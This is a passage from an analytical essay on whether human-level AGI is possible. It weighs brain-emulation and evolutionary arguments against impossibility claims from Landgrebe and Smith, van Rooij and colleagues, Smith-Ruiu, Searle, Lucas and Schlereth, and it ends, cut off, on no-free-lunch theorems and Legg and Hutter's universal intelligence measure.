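To show that a computer could perform at human level, though, we need a simulation that is fast enough as well as accurate enough. A simulation that took a century to reproduce one second of brain activity could satisfy Deutsch's principle, but it would fail any task with a deadline, including an ordinary conversation.

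### Simulations and the things they simulate

People usually simulate something to understand or predict it, and don't expect the simulation to replace it. Engineers simulate new aircraft, for example, but the simulations don't carry passengers. This is a good reason not to assume that a simulated brain would do everything a brain does.

Whether a simulation can replace the original depends on what we want from it. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, because a correct sum is equally useful whatever produced it. The same is true of translations and proofs. A simulated plumber, however, would need a robot body to mend a real tap. The objection therefore limits what a program can do without a body, but it doesn't show that a program cannot do intellectual work.

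A second objection uses the double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon become large. An error that doubled every second would be about a million times as large after twenty seconds (2²⁰ is roughly a million). According to the objection, no computer can perfectly simulate even this simple device, so we can't assume that one could simulate a brain.

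The objection is correct about *perfect* simulation by a Turing machine. Deutsch points out that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate any system in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously, because it accepts only a countable number of inputs and the system has a continuum of states. That includes an ordinary pendulum, so chaos isn't even needed to make the point. (His principle survives because classical physics is false, and he argues that a quantum computer could simulate real systems perfectly.)

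But a simulation can produce a typical path for a double pendulum without predicting the exact path of a particular one. Even a second real double pendulum, released from the same position as carefully as possible, would soon move differently from the first, though it would still move as double pendulums do. Similarly, to count as AGI, a system only has to do tasks as well as people do. It doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say.

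Turing (1950) gave much the same answer to the objection that the nervous system is continuous while digital computers work in separate steps. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but it could give "the right sort of answer". Asked for the value of π, it might choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, picking 3.14 most often. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

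This reply assumes that small errors don't destroy the ability we care about. If thinking depended on extremely fine physical detail, a slightly inaccurate simulation of a brain might produce activity that looked typical but solved no problems. That seems unlikely, because a mild fever or a strong coffee presumably disturbs the brain far more than a rounding error would, and people can still think. The double pendulum gives us no reason to believe thinking is so fragile, because errors in simulating a pendulum don't show whether a simulated brain could still solve problems.

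### What evolution tells us about the difficulty

Chalmers's second argument starts from how human intelligence came about.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

People have foresight and evolution doesn't, so people should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to make clear that the argument assumes evolution had no supernatural help or extraordinary luck.

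A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking complained that Chalmers had mixed up natural, artificial and virtual evolution in a talk on the subject. Shulman and Bostrom avoid this confusion by separating two arguments. The first is that engineers could create human-level intelligence by repeating evolution inside a computer. The second is that evolution's success is evidence that creating such intelligence isn't very hard, whatever method engineers use.

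Repeating evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations to simulate one neuron for one second, and simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running 10⁹ times faster than real time. That comes to 10³⁷ operations per second. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models of neurons, they give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed about 10¹⁶ operations per second. A century of progress at the rate they cite would multiply that by roughly 10¹⁵, only just reaching the bottom of the range.

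Engineers could leave out much of this work, because a great deal of it went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, but they find no good way to estimate the reduction and doubt that it would be large enough.

The argument from difficulty doesn't require these calculations. It assumes that if intelligence wasn't too hard for evolution to produce, it won't be extremely hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this can beg the question, because confidence in engineers needs a basis other than evolution. Someone who already had enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the evidence from evolution.

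### Observers who were bound to find success

Both versions of the evolutionary argument also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. We can't establish this just by observing that we evolved. Even if human-level intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who evolved and asked how hard it was for such intelligence to evolve would be on one of those planets.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You know only that you are one of these people. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers that exist. Heads and tails are then equally likely, since you would find yourself in this situation either way. If you also adopt the *self-indication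 assumption*, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads.

The self-sampling assumption therefore implies that our existence alone is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. If we add the self-indication assumption and start by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely, the easy one becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, a ratio that no fossil could realistically outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

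Without the self-indication assumption, we need evidence that we weren't bound to find, and octopuses provide some. Our last common ancestor with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved complex memory and tool use separately from us. We were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors but not among theirs, so evolving these abilities from such a nervous system probably wasn't absurdly difficult. Luck could still have played a large part earlier, when nervous systems first evolved, or later, after animals had reached roughly the level of an octopus or a crow.

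The timing of evolution provides more evidence. If human-level intelligence required a long series of very improbable steps, then on planets where it evolved, it would usually appear near the end of the planet's habitable life. Earth may have had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests fewer than eight such steps. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But this limits only the number of improbable steps, and a single step could have been improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

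Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. In his reply, Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, but he accepts that the doubts are serious enough to give evolution "a secondary role" and make emulation his main argument.

That seems right, because emulation would copy what evolution found without repeating the search, so its success doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was. The selection effect also doesn't undermine the claim that human-level intelligence is physically possible, since even one lucky success shows that physics permits it.

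### What the argument leaves open

Even if the brain premise is true, we can't infer from it when anyone will build AGI or what it will cost. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that AGI must be possible and that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He wrote before modern language models, and many people would now reject his second claim, but the two claims are consistent. Chalmers thought in 2010 that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. The existence of brains isn't evidence for his forecast over an earlier or later one.

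The argument also doesn't establish whether present methods are enough. A language model isn't an emulation of a brain, so someone could accept Chalmers's whole argument about emulation and still think that training larger language models will never produce AGI.

The argument also supports only the possibility of AI at the level brains have reached. An emulation of an average adult would meet Chalmers's standard but fall well short of METR's, which requires expert-level work in most non-physical jobs. No single brain meets that requirement. Emulations of many different experts might meet it together, but then we would have to decide whether a team counts as one system.

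The claim that AI can exceed human intelligence needs a separate argument. Chalmers notes that, past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately won't make the emulation more intelligent. Modifying emulations, or running them on faster hardware or in large groups, might help people find a route to greater intelligence, but the existence of human brains doesn't prove that any of these would work.

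### How much work the definition does

We can test whether the human-level definition makes the argument succeed by using a different one. Goertzel's preferred definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited resources, doesn't mention humans. The existence-proof argument then needs the added premise that people have this ability, which hardly anyone denies. The rest of the argument stays the same, and it still depends on the brain premise.

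If a computer can simulate any finite physical system, it can simulate a chimpanzee's brain as well as a human's. Deutsch's reasoning would then also show that chimpanzee-level machines are possible, although nobody defines AGI as chimpanzee-level intelligence.

The human-level definition makes the first line of the argument trivial and, because it counts only performance, allows an emulation to qualify whether or not it has a mind. Neither effect gives us a reason to believe that an artefact can do what a brain does. That reason has to come from biology and physics. The evidence there is good, but Chalmers and Deutsch both acknowledge that it doesn't completely settle the question.

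## Arguments that machines cannot reach human level

Someone can accept that the brain is a physical object and still deny that anyone will build a machine to match it. Some argue that mathematics cannot describe a brain well enough, others that the search for a suitable program would take too long, and others that the list of things people can do has no end. They also mean different things by "AGI" and by "impossible".

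### Modelling a brain with mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the human brain mathematically. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
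3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for systems that nobody can model well enough to predict with the reliability technology requires. They also say that averaging over space and time loses information about such systems, and that a system's next step depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation has this kind of dependence, since a remark may answer something said an hour ago.

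Rapaport observes that complex systems are then unpredictable almost by definition. This makes the fourth premise trivial and the first very hard to establish, because Landgrebe and Smith can't call the brain complex until they have shown that no model could predict it. They could instead define complexity by the two features, which researchers can look for in a brain, but then they would have to prove that no model can handle systems with those features.

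Rapaport finds gaps in Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines cannot reach human level. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open types that nobody has invented yet. He also points out that they overlook existing tools. They list three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he adds three more, including one that AI researchers at his and Smith's university have worked with for some forty years. The complexity scientists whose work they cite disagree with them, writing that "complex systems are algorithmic".

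Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. Even that may overstate their result, because the limit applies to emulating brains and extends to AGI only if the second premise is true.

Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation more strictly than Chalmers does. One system *simulates* another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same steps. Two students who reach the same answer to a long multiplication by different methods simulate each other, but they emulate each other only if their working matches line by line. A definition of AGI by performance requires only simulation, and not even an exact one. Rapaport asks whose brain the engineers should copy, since there is no generic brain. His colleague Stuart Shapiro pointed out that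 human intelligence covers a range, so an AGI only has to fall within that range.

Landgrebe and Smith start with a human-level goal, but their second premise turns it into a requirement about process, so they need a reason to think that no other process could reach the goal. The reason seems to be that they expect an AGI to act almost without error. They say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks in natural environments, and they want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that people aren't perfect drivers either. He thinks that self-driving cars might cause new kinds of accident, but that what matters is whether they have fewer serious accidents in total.

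They apply the same high standard to language, which they consider both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argue that people understand one another because they share background knowledge, language narrows down what a speaker could mean, and speakers form and interpret remarks according to their intentions at the time. They conclude that nobody can build a model that predicts how such an exchange will go, and that there is "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Rapaport answers that a system might converse well enough without predicting the conversation, and that the point about training material applies only to machines that learn statistically from samples. Even for those machines, the point now looks doubtful, because engineers have trained language models on samples of text, and the models converse well enough for Chen and colleagues to count adequate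 conversation among the abilities that AI already has.

Applying the argument to people shows that its second premise is weak. If acting competently in a complex world required exact predictions, no person would be competent. And if a worker could replace a colleague only by emulating the colleague's brain, nobody could take over anyone else's job.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that human thinking is a form of computation, so some algorithm behaves as people do. They argue that finding such an algorithm by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data. AGI would then be possible in principle but computationally infeasible.

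They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might display in it. She must find an algorithm *A* that behaves approximately like a human.

To prove anything about this task, van Rooij and colleagues have to say exactly what "approximately" means. They encode each situation as a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might display in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia has room for a program of at most *K* bits, and her algorithm must satisfy this condition:

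Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something human in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance. The margin must be *non-negligible*, which means that for some fixed number *d* it is at least 1/*n*ᵈ once *n* is large enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her probability of success must also be non-negligible.

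This is a very low bar. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and people might display two of them. Choosing at random gives a human behaviour 25% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/*n*², the algorithm has to be right only 25.01% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose. They reason that if even this task is intractable, building a convincing imitation of a person must be at least as hard.

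### How the proof works

The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to Perfect-vs-Chance, an artificial puzzle unrelated to human thought. The solver receives examples, each pairing a string of *n* bits with a label, 0 or 1. It is promised that either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a minute amount, such as 1/2^√*n*. The solver must work out which is true.

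The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. A fast method for doing it would give us fast methods for a huge family of problems, including many for which computer scientists have sought one for decades. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so "intractable" here depends on that conjecture.

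Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose some learning method *M* could solve AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give *M* the examples.
3. Run *M* many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

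If a perfect program exists, *M* has a non-negligible chance of finding one that beats the coin, so after enough runs it almost certainly will. If no program beats the coin noticeably, *M* can't find one, however often it runs. For strings of *n* = 10,000 bits and a margin of 1/*n*², *M* sometimes produces a program whose advantage over the coin is at least one in a hundred million in the first case. In the second case, the advantage is at most about one in 10³⁰. Detecting the larger advantage would take about 10¹⁶ examples, or *n*⁴, which is large but still polynomial.

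*M* would therefore quickly solve a puzzle that supposedly has no fast solution, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously. They also think engineers could not avoid the problem by building language, reasoning and perception separately, because a tractable way of combining the parts would be a tractable way of building the whole.

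### Which examples the learner has to handle

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof fails at the second step. Dr Ingenia needed a method that could learn from examples of human behaviour, but the second step gives that method the examples from an arbitrary puzzle and assumes that it will still work. A method that is excellent at learning how people behave might be unable to learn labels that have nothing to do with people.

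Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter *D* in two senses, which makes the change easy to miss. When they introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In their appendix, the method has to succeed "regardless of the distribution *D*". If *D* can be any distribution throughout, the theorem holds, but it shows only that no tractable method can learn from every source of examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently.

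He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the behaviour being human, so someone could replace "AGI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and derive that this is intractable too, although engineers did it in 2012. The substitution works even for learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is obviously easy.

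To show that a particular problem is hard, we have to look at its structure. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The general problem is NP-complete, but it becomes easy when each clause contains only two terms, so we can't conclude that a given formula is hard just because it is a satisfiability problem.

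Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of building AGI, because the real task is messier than Dr Ingenia's. Perfect data and a low standard for success make her task easier than the real one, but having to learn from any distribution makes it harder. They haven't shown that her task is easier overall, so their theorem doesn't establish that lower bound.

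One possible defence is that the distributions in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, since the proof needs only those that some efficient procedure can sample. Guerzhoy takes both the paper and van Rooij's comments on social media to imply that this restriction matters, but he replies that it excludes far too little. It still allows examples whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it, and no one has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. A report of a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024) states the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This doesn't meet the objection either, because the missing assumption is about the data.

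Guerzhoy considers ways to repair the proof. The most direct is to describe human behaviour precisely as a mathematical distribution and prove that the distribution is hard to learn, but nobody has such a description. Another is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as the puzzle. He doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but the learner's task may become easy if the examples include their notes, or unnatural if the notes are left out. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, so an AGI wouldn't need to.

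A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. No method is best for every problem, but engineers need only one that suits human behaviour. They succeeded with ImageNet partly because they chose a type of neural network whose biases suit natural images. There may be no comparable biases for AGI, or people may never find them, but neither has been proved. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and his objection doesn't affect that part of their case.

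### What the theorem would show if it were repaired

A child learns much of her community's behaviour, including its language, from examples. If learning to behave like people from examples were intractable for every possible method, it would be intractable for her. Van Rooij and colleagues could reasonably reply that evolution has given children helpful biases. But they would then be conceding that the right biases make the problem tractable, and they would have to explain why engineers couldn't supply such biases too.

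The definition in the proof also differs from the one in the introduction. Van Rooij and colleagues first describe AGI as human-level AI that can "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". In the proof, Dr Ingenia's algorithm succeeds only when it does what people might do. A chess program that always won with moves no person would think of would fail this test, despite playing better than anyone alive. The phrase "human(-like or -level)" covers both standards, but the theorem, even if repaired, would apply only to imitating people. Engineers might still reach human-level performance in another way, such as by having a system practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

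Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail to clear the low bar of beating chance. This is hard to believe of typed conversation, where a random string of a hundred characters is almost never a sensible reply. A program that replied sensibly one time in ten would beat chance by a wide margin. Their best defence is that intractability concerns how quickly the required computation grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't refute their argument. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish how much computation is needed at the level of complexity that people deal with.

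### "Any intellectual task that a human can do"

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu makes a non-mathematical argument in *AGI is impossible* (The Hinternet, 2025). He takes a definition of AGI that ChatGPT gave him, a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do", and asks which tasks that includes.

Speaking Karakalpak is one of the things humans can do, since about 870,000 people in and around a province of Uzbekistan speak it. In March 2025 ChatGPT was bad at Karakalpak and sometimes gave Smith-Ruiu Turkish examples instead. By this standard it was not yet an AGI, although he expected AI to handle the language competently by 2027. But Karakalpak blends into neighbouring languages, and there could be a village whose speech nobody has classified. Humans can also speak as those villagers do, or use the private language of one household or couple. Smith-Ruiu imagines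 twins who call cows "bows" to see how their mother's face changes, and lovers who say "I'm cleepy" at bedtime.

Smith-Ruiu rejects the answer an engineer might give, that the system would need only a quick adjustment to handle the village's speech. By this reasoning, he argues, an AI that knew only English would already be an AGI, since someone could adjust it to handle Russian. He thinks Russian seems a more important omission only because states have standardised it and given it prestige. The list of tasks never ends, so anyone who announces that AGI has arrived has made an arbitrary and political decision about where to stop.

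Smith-Ruiu's argument succeeds if the definition is taken literally, but it then rules out people as well as machines. He counts every task that at least one person somewhere can do, and no human has ever been able to do all of them, just as nobody matches the best human at every task. Nobody speaks Karakalpak, Chuvash, Latin and the dialect of every village, and the twins don't know what the lovers say to each other.

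The argument also doesn't show that anything is wrong with machines. Smith-Ruiu himself says AGI would be possible in a world of universal surveillance, where neural implants let AI learn the rules of every private game as soon as the players do. He thinks this would be the worst outcome of all. But if more information would be enough to make the machine an AGI, the obstacle was its lack of access to that information, and human outsiders have the same problem.

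After readers objected, Smith-Ruiu revised the definition in a second essay for The Hinternet. He now thinks AGI's defenders mean a system that could in principle learn any intellectual task that humans can do. Such a system would have to be able to work out the sounds and grammar of Karakalpak when it meets the language, as a human linguist would, but wouldn't have to know it already. He accepts that the same applies to the couple's private language and to the secret rituals of a healer in the mountains of Madagascar.

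With this change he gives up the argument for impossibility, because a list of things a system can't yet do doesn't show that it can't learn them. The question becomes whether a machine can learn as widely as people can, and only evidence about machines could answer it. The revised wording still leaves open which human sets the standard, and this matters because an average adult couldn't learn everything the most capable specialist could.

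He also admits that he left the word "intellectual" out of the first essay, which is how the twins got into it. People tease their mothers for the feeling, not to solve a problem. He refuses to back down on this point. He says people really wish to be admired or loved, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong, rather than to perform intellectual tasks. He argues that a definition that leaves this out encourages people to think of themselves as information systems.

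That may be a good reason to dislike the definition, but it isn't a reason to think that no machine could meet it. The verdict changes with each wording:

- If AGI must do *everything people do*, including having the feelings that are the point of a game, no amount of skill will be enough, and the question becomes whether machines can feel.
- If it must do *every intellectual task that anyone can do*, no machine is likely to manage it, and no person does.
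- If it must be *able to learn any intellectual task*, the question is open.

Bachman argues similarly in *Why AGI is impossible*. He says that AI will never master all human intellectual tasks because the reward signals, the feedback that teaches a model which answers are good, are inconsistent in too many areas. He would restrict AGI to tasks on which professionals agree about what is good and bad. That restriction makes the question of whether AGI is possible answerable. But his argument that AGI is impossible under the broader definition is weak, because if critics can't agree on which poems are good, there is no agreed human standard for a machine to fall short of.

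### Performing a task and understanding it

John Searle's Chinese room, introduced in 1980, is the best-known argument that skill does not guarantee understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols to send back answers that a native speaker would accept, but he understands none of it. A computer running a program also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

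Searle concludes that a program cannot understand anything just by being the right program, a conceptual limit that more computing power would not remove. But his thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's, so if AGI means performing as well as people do, the room has already reached that level in written Chinese. His argument counts against AGI only if the definition also requires understanding.

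The usual objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of the system. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single neuron in their brain does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Searle thought brains have causal powers that produce understanding and that a program alone lacks, but he accepted that an artefact with the same powers would understand too. So even if the definition of AGI requires understanding, his argument leaves room for an AGI that isn't merely a computer running a program.

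### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. Gödel considered any consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply. He showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". Because the rules are consistent, they can't prove the sentence, so it is true. Lucas held that, for any machine working by such rules, people can see that this sentence is true although the machine can't prove it.

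In Lucas's argument, "AGI" means a computer with all of a person's mathematical insight, and "impossible" has its strictest sense. The argument is weak because we know that the machine's Gödel sentence is true only if we know that the machine's rules are consistent. The machine can itself prove that if its rules are consistent, the sentence is true. To do better, Lucas would have to know that the rules are consistent, and he would probably have no way to find out for a program complex enough to match a human mathematician.

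Similar sentences cause trouble for people. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with one that says, in effect, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that the rest of us are more intelligent than Lucas. A machine's inability to prove one specially constructed sentence about itself also wouldn't change its score on any ordinary list of tasks. Chalmers pointed out that even if Penrose is right that brains use physical processes no computer can reproduce, engineers might still build a device that uses them.

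### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

In a series of papers, Schlereth claims to prove that AGI is mathematically impossible, on the basis of what he calls the "infinite choice barrier". He posted the papers to PhilPapers, where authors upload their own work, and they have had little independent review. That doesn't make the proofs wrong, but a claim this strong needs checking, and readers can't assume that a competent referee has done it.

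A summary on the forum Hacker News of the third paper, *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, bases the argument on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A list of the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly *incompressible*, meaning that no program much shorter than the list can print it. According to the summary, many real problems, especially those that involve social meaning and shifting contexts, are incompressible and therefore "unlearnable by any finite algorithm".

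A finite program can store any finite body of facts, even one that is hard to compress, such as a telephone directory, so incompressibility alone doesn't put those facts beyond a machine. A program can't predict new entries from old ones when there is no pattern, but people can't either. If social meaning had no pattern that a finite system could learn, children would never learn it. It is also hard to prove that a given problem is incompressible. Most long strings are incompressible, but mathematicians can't, in general, prove that a particular one is.

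Schlereth could avoid this result by claiming that people are not finite algorithms, but he would need separate evidence for that claim because it is the point in dispute. The first reply on the forum was that, "unless you believe in magic", the human brain proves that human-level general intelligence is possible. The brain's example alone does not show that a computer could do the same, but Schlereth still has to explain how people manage tasks that he says no finite algorithm can learn.

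The table compares the arguments, with Smith-Ruiu's two definitions in separate rows.

| Argument | What "AGI" means | Sense of "impossible" | Would the reasoning rule out humans? | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Human-level intelligence, achieved by emulating a brain | They claim mathematical impossibility, but support only a limit on known mathematics | Yes, if competence requires exact prediction | Rapaport: an AGI needs neither perfect predictions nor a copied brain |
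| Van Rooij and colleagues | A program, learned from examples, that behaves as people do | Computationally infeasible | Yes, it would stop children learning from examples | Guerzhoy: the proof concerns arbitrary examples, not human behaviour |
| Smith-Ruiu's first definition | A system that can do any intellectual task that anyone can do | Unachievable without total surveillance | Yes, every individual | No person can do all these tasks either |
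| Smith-Ruiu's revised definition | A system that can learn any such task | He no longer shows that it is impossible | Perhaps, depending on which human sets the standard | None needed, as the question is open |
| Searle | A program that understands | Conceptually impossible for a program alone | No, because he credits brains with special causal powers | Human-level performance doesn't require understanding |
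| Lucas and Penrose | A computer with human mathematical insight | Logically impossible for any computer | Yes, similar sentences defeat people | We can't be sure that a human-level program's rules are consistent |
| Schlereth | An algorithm that copes with open-ended problems | Mathematically impossible for any finite algorithm | Yes, unless people are not finite algorithms | People learn the tasks he calls unlearnable |

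## What follows if "general" means every possible task

Smith-Ruiu's list of tasks was endless, but it included only things people do. If "general" means able to do every *possible* task, the list also includes things no person can do, and AGI is impossible however engineers build it.

One possible task is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses this problem to argue that defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem is either impossible to satisfy or empty. He says that a definition restricted to problems a machine could solve gets all its content from the restriction. He is right that the unrestricted definition is impossible to satisfy, but the restricted one isn't empty, because a limited list of problems can still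 be long and varied, and a machine can fail to solve them.

People fail the unrestricted definition too. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company whose new AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most people can't do these things either. A person could do the multiplication on paper, but Yampolskiy also lists things that narrow AI has done and people can't, such as working out someone's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the back of the eye.

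He also quotes a thought experiment from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the signals into a fixed random order. No information would be lost, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring signals belonging together. The example illustrates a mathematical result about learning but doesn't prove anything about brains.

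### No free lunch

The result belongs to a family of "no free lunch" theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Suppose a learner sees the correct label, 0 or 1, for some of a finite set of inputs and has to predict the rest. Every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right on average, when every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally.

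We can check this by hand with three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, which can be labeled in eight ways. A learner sees the labels of *a* and *b* and predicts the label of *c*. One learner, the copier, predicts that *c* has the same label as *b*, and another, the contrarian, predicts that it doesn't.

| Labels of *a*, *b*, *c* | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
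| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no learner could do better. After a learner has seen *a* and *b*, two labellings remain, one with *c* = 0 and one with *c* = 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could get around the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a rule for choosing between the copier and the contrarian is itself a learner and also scores four out of eight.

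If a general learner has to beat chance on this average, there are no general learners, human or artificial. But the average gives every labelling equal weight, even though some labellings are more common in the world than others. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are neighbouring points in a photograph, and the label records whether each is light or dark. Neighbouring points usually match, so *c* might match *b* in 90% of the photographs we see. The copier would be right 90% of the time and the contrarian 10%. The theorem would still be true, but we would have no reason to care about the average it describes.

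With more inputs, nearly all possible labellings are noise, with almost no pattern to learn. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so a full list of labels takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lists. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs are 1,000 bits long or shorter, so fewer than one labelling in eight million can be produced by a program even that much shorter than the list itself. The AI researcher François Chollet says in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which Yampolskiy quotes at length, that our universe is a specialised environment because of its particular laws of physics, so the tasks that matter in it are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks.

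Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in terms of energy in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This claim differs from the theorem, and it assumes that every task needs its own share. A pocket calculator can add billions of different pairs of numbers without learning each sum separately.

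There is better evidence that breadth can make a system worse at individual tasks. Training one model on several tasks can reduce its performance on them when the tasks conflict, and AlphaFold, which was built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, did so more accurately than any earlier method. This is a good reason to expect specialized systems to outperform general ones on many tasks, but a system can be broad without being the best at anything.

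### Weighting every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found a way to measure performance across all computable environments without treating them equally. Their *universal intelligence* (2007) gives an agent *π* this score:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
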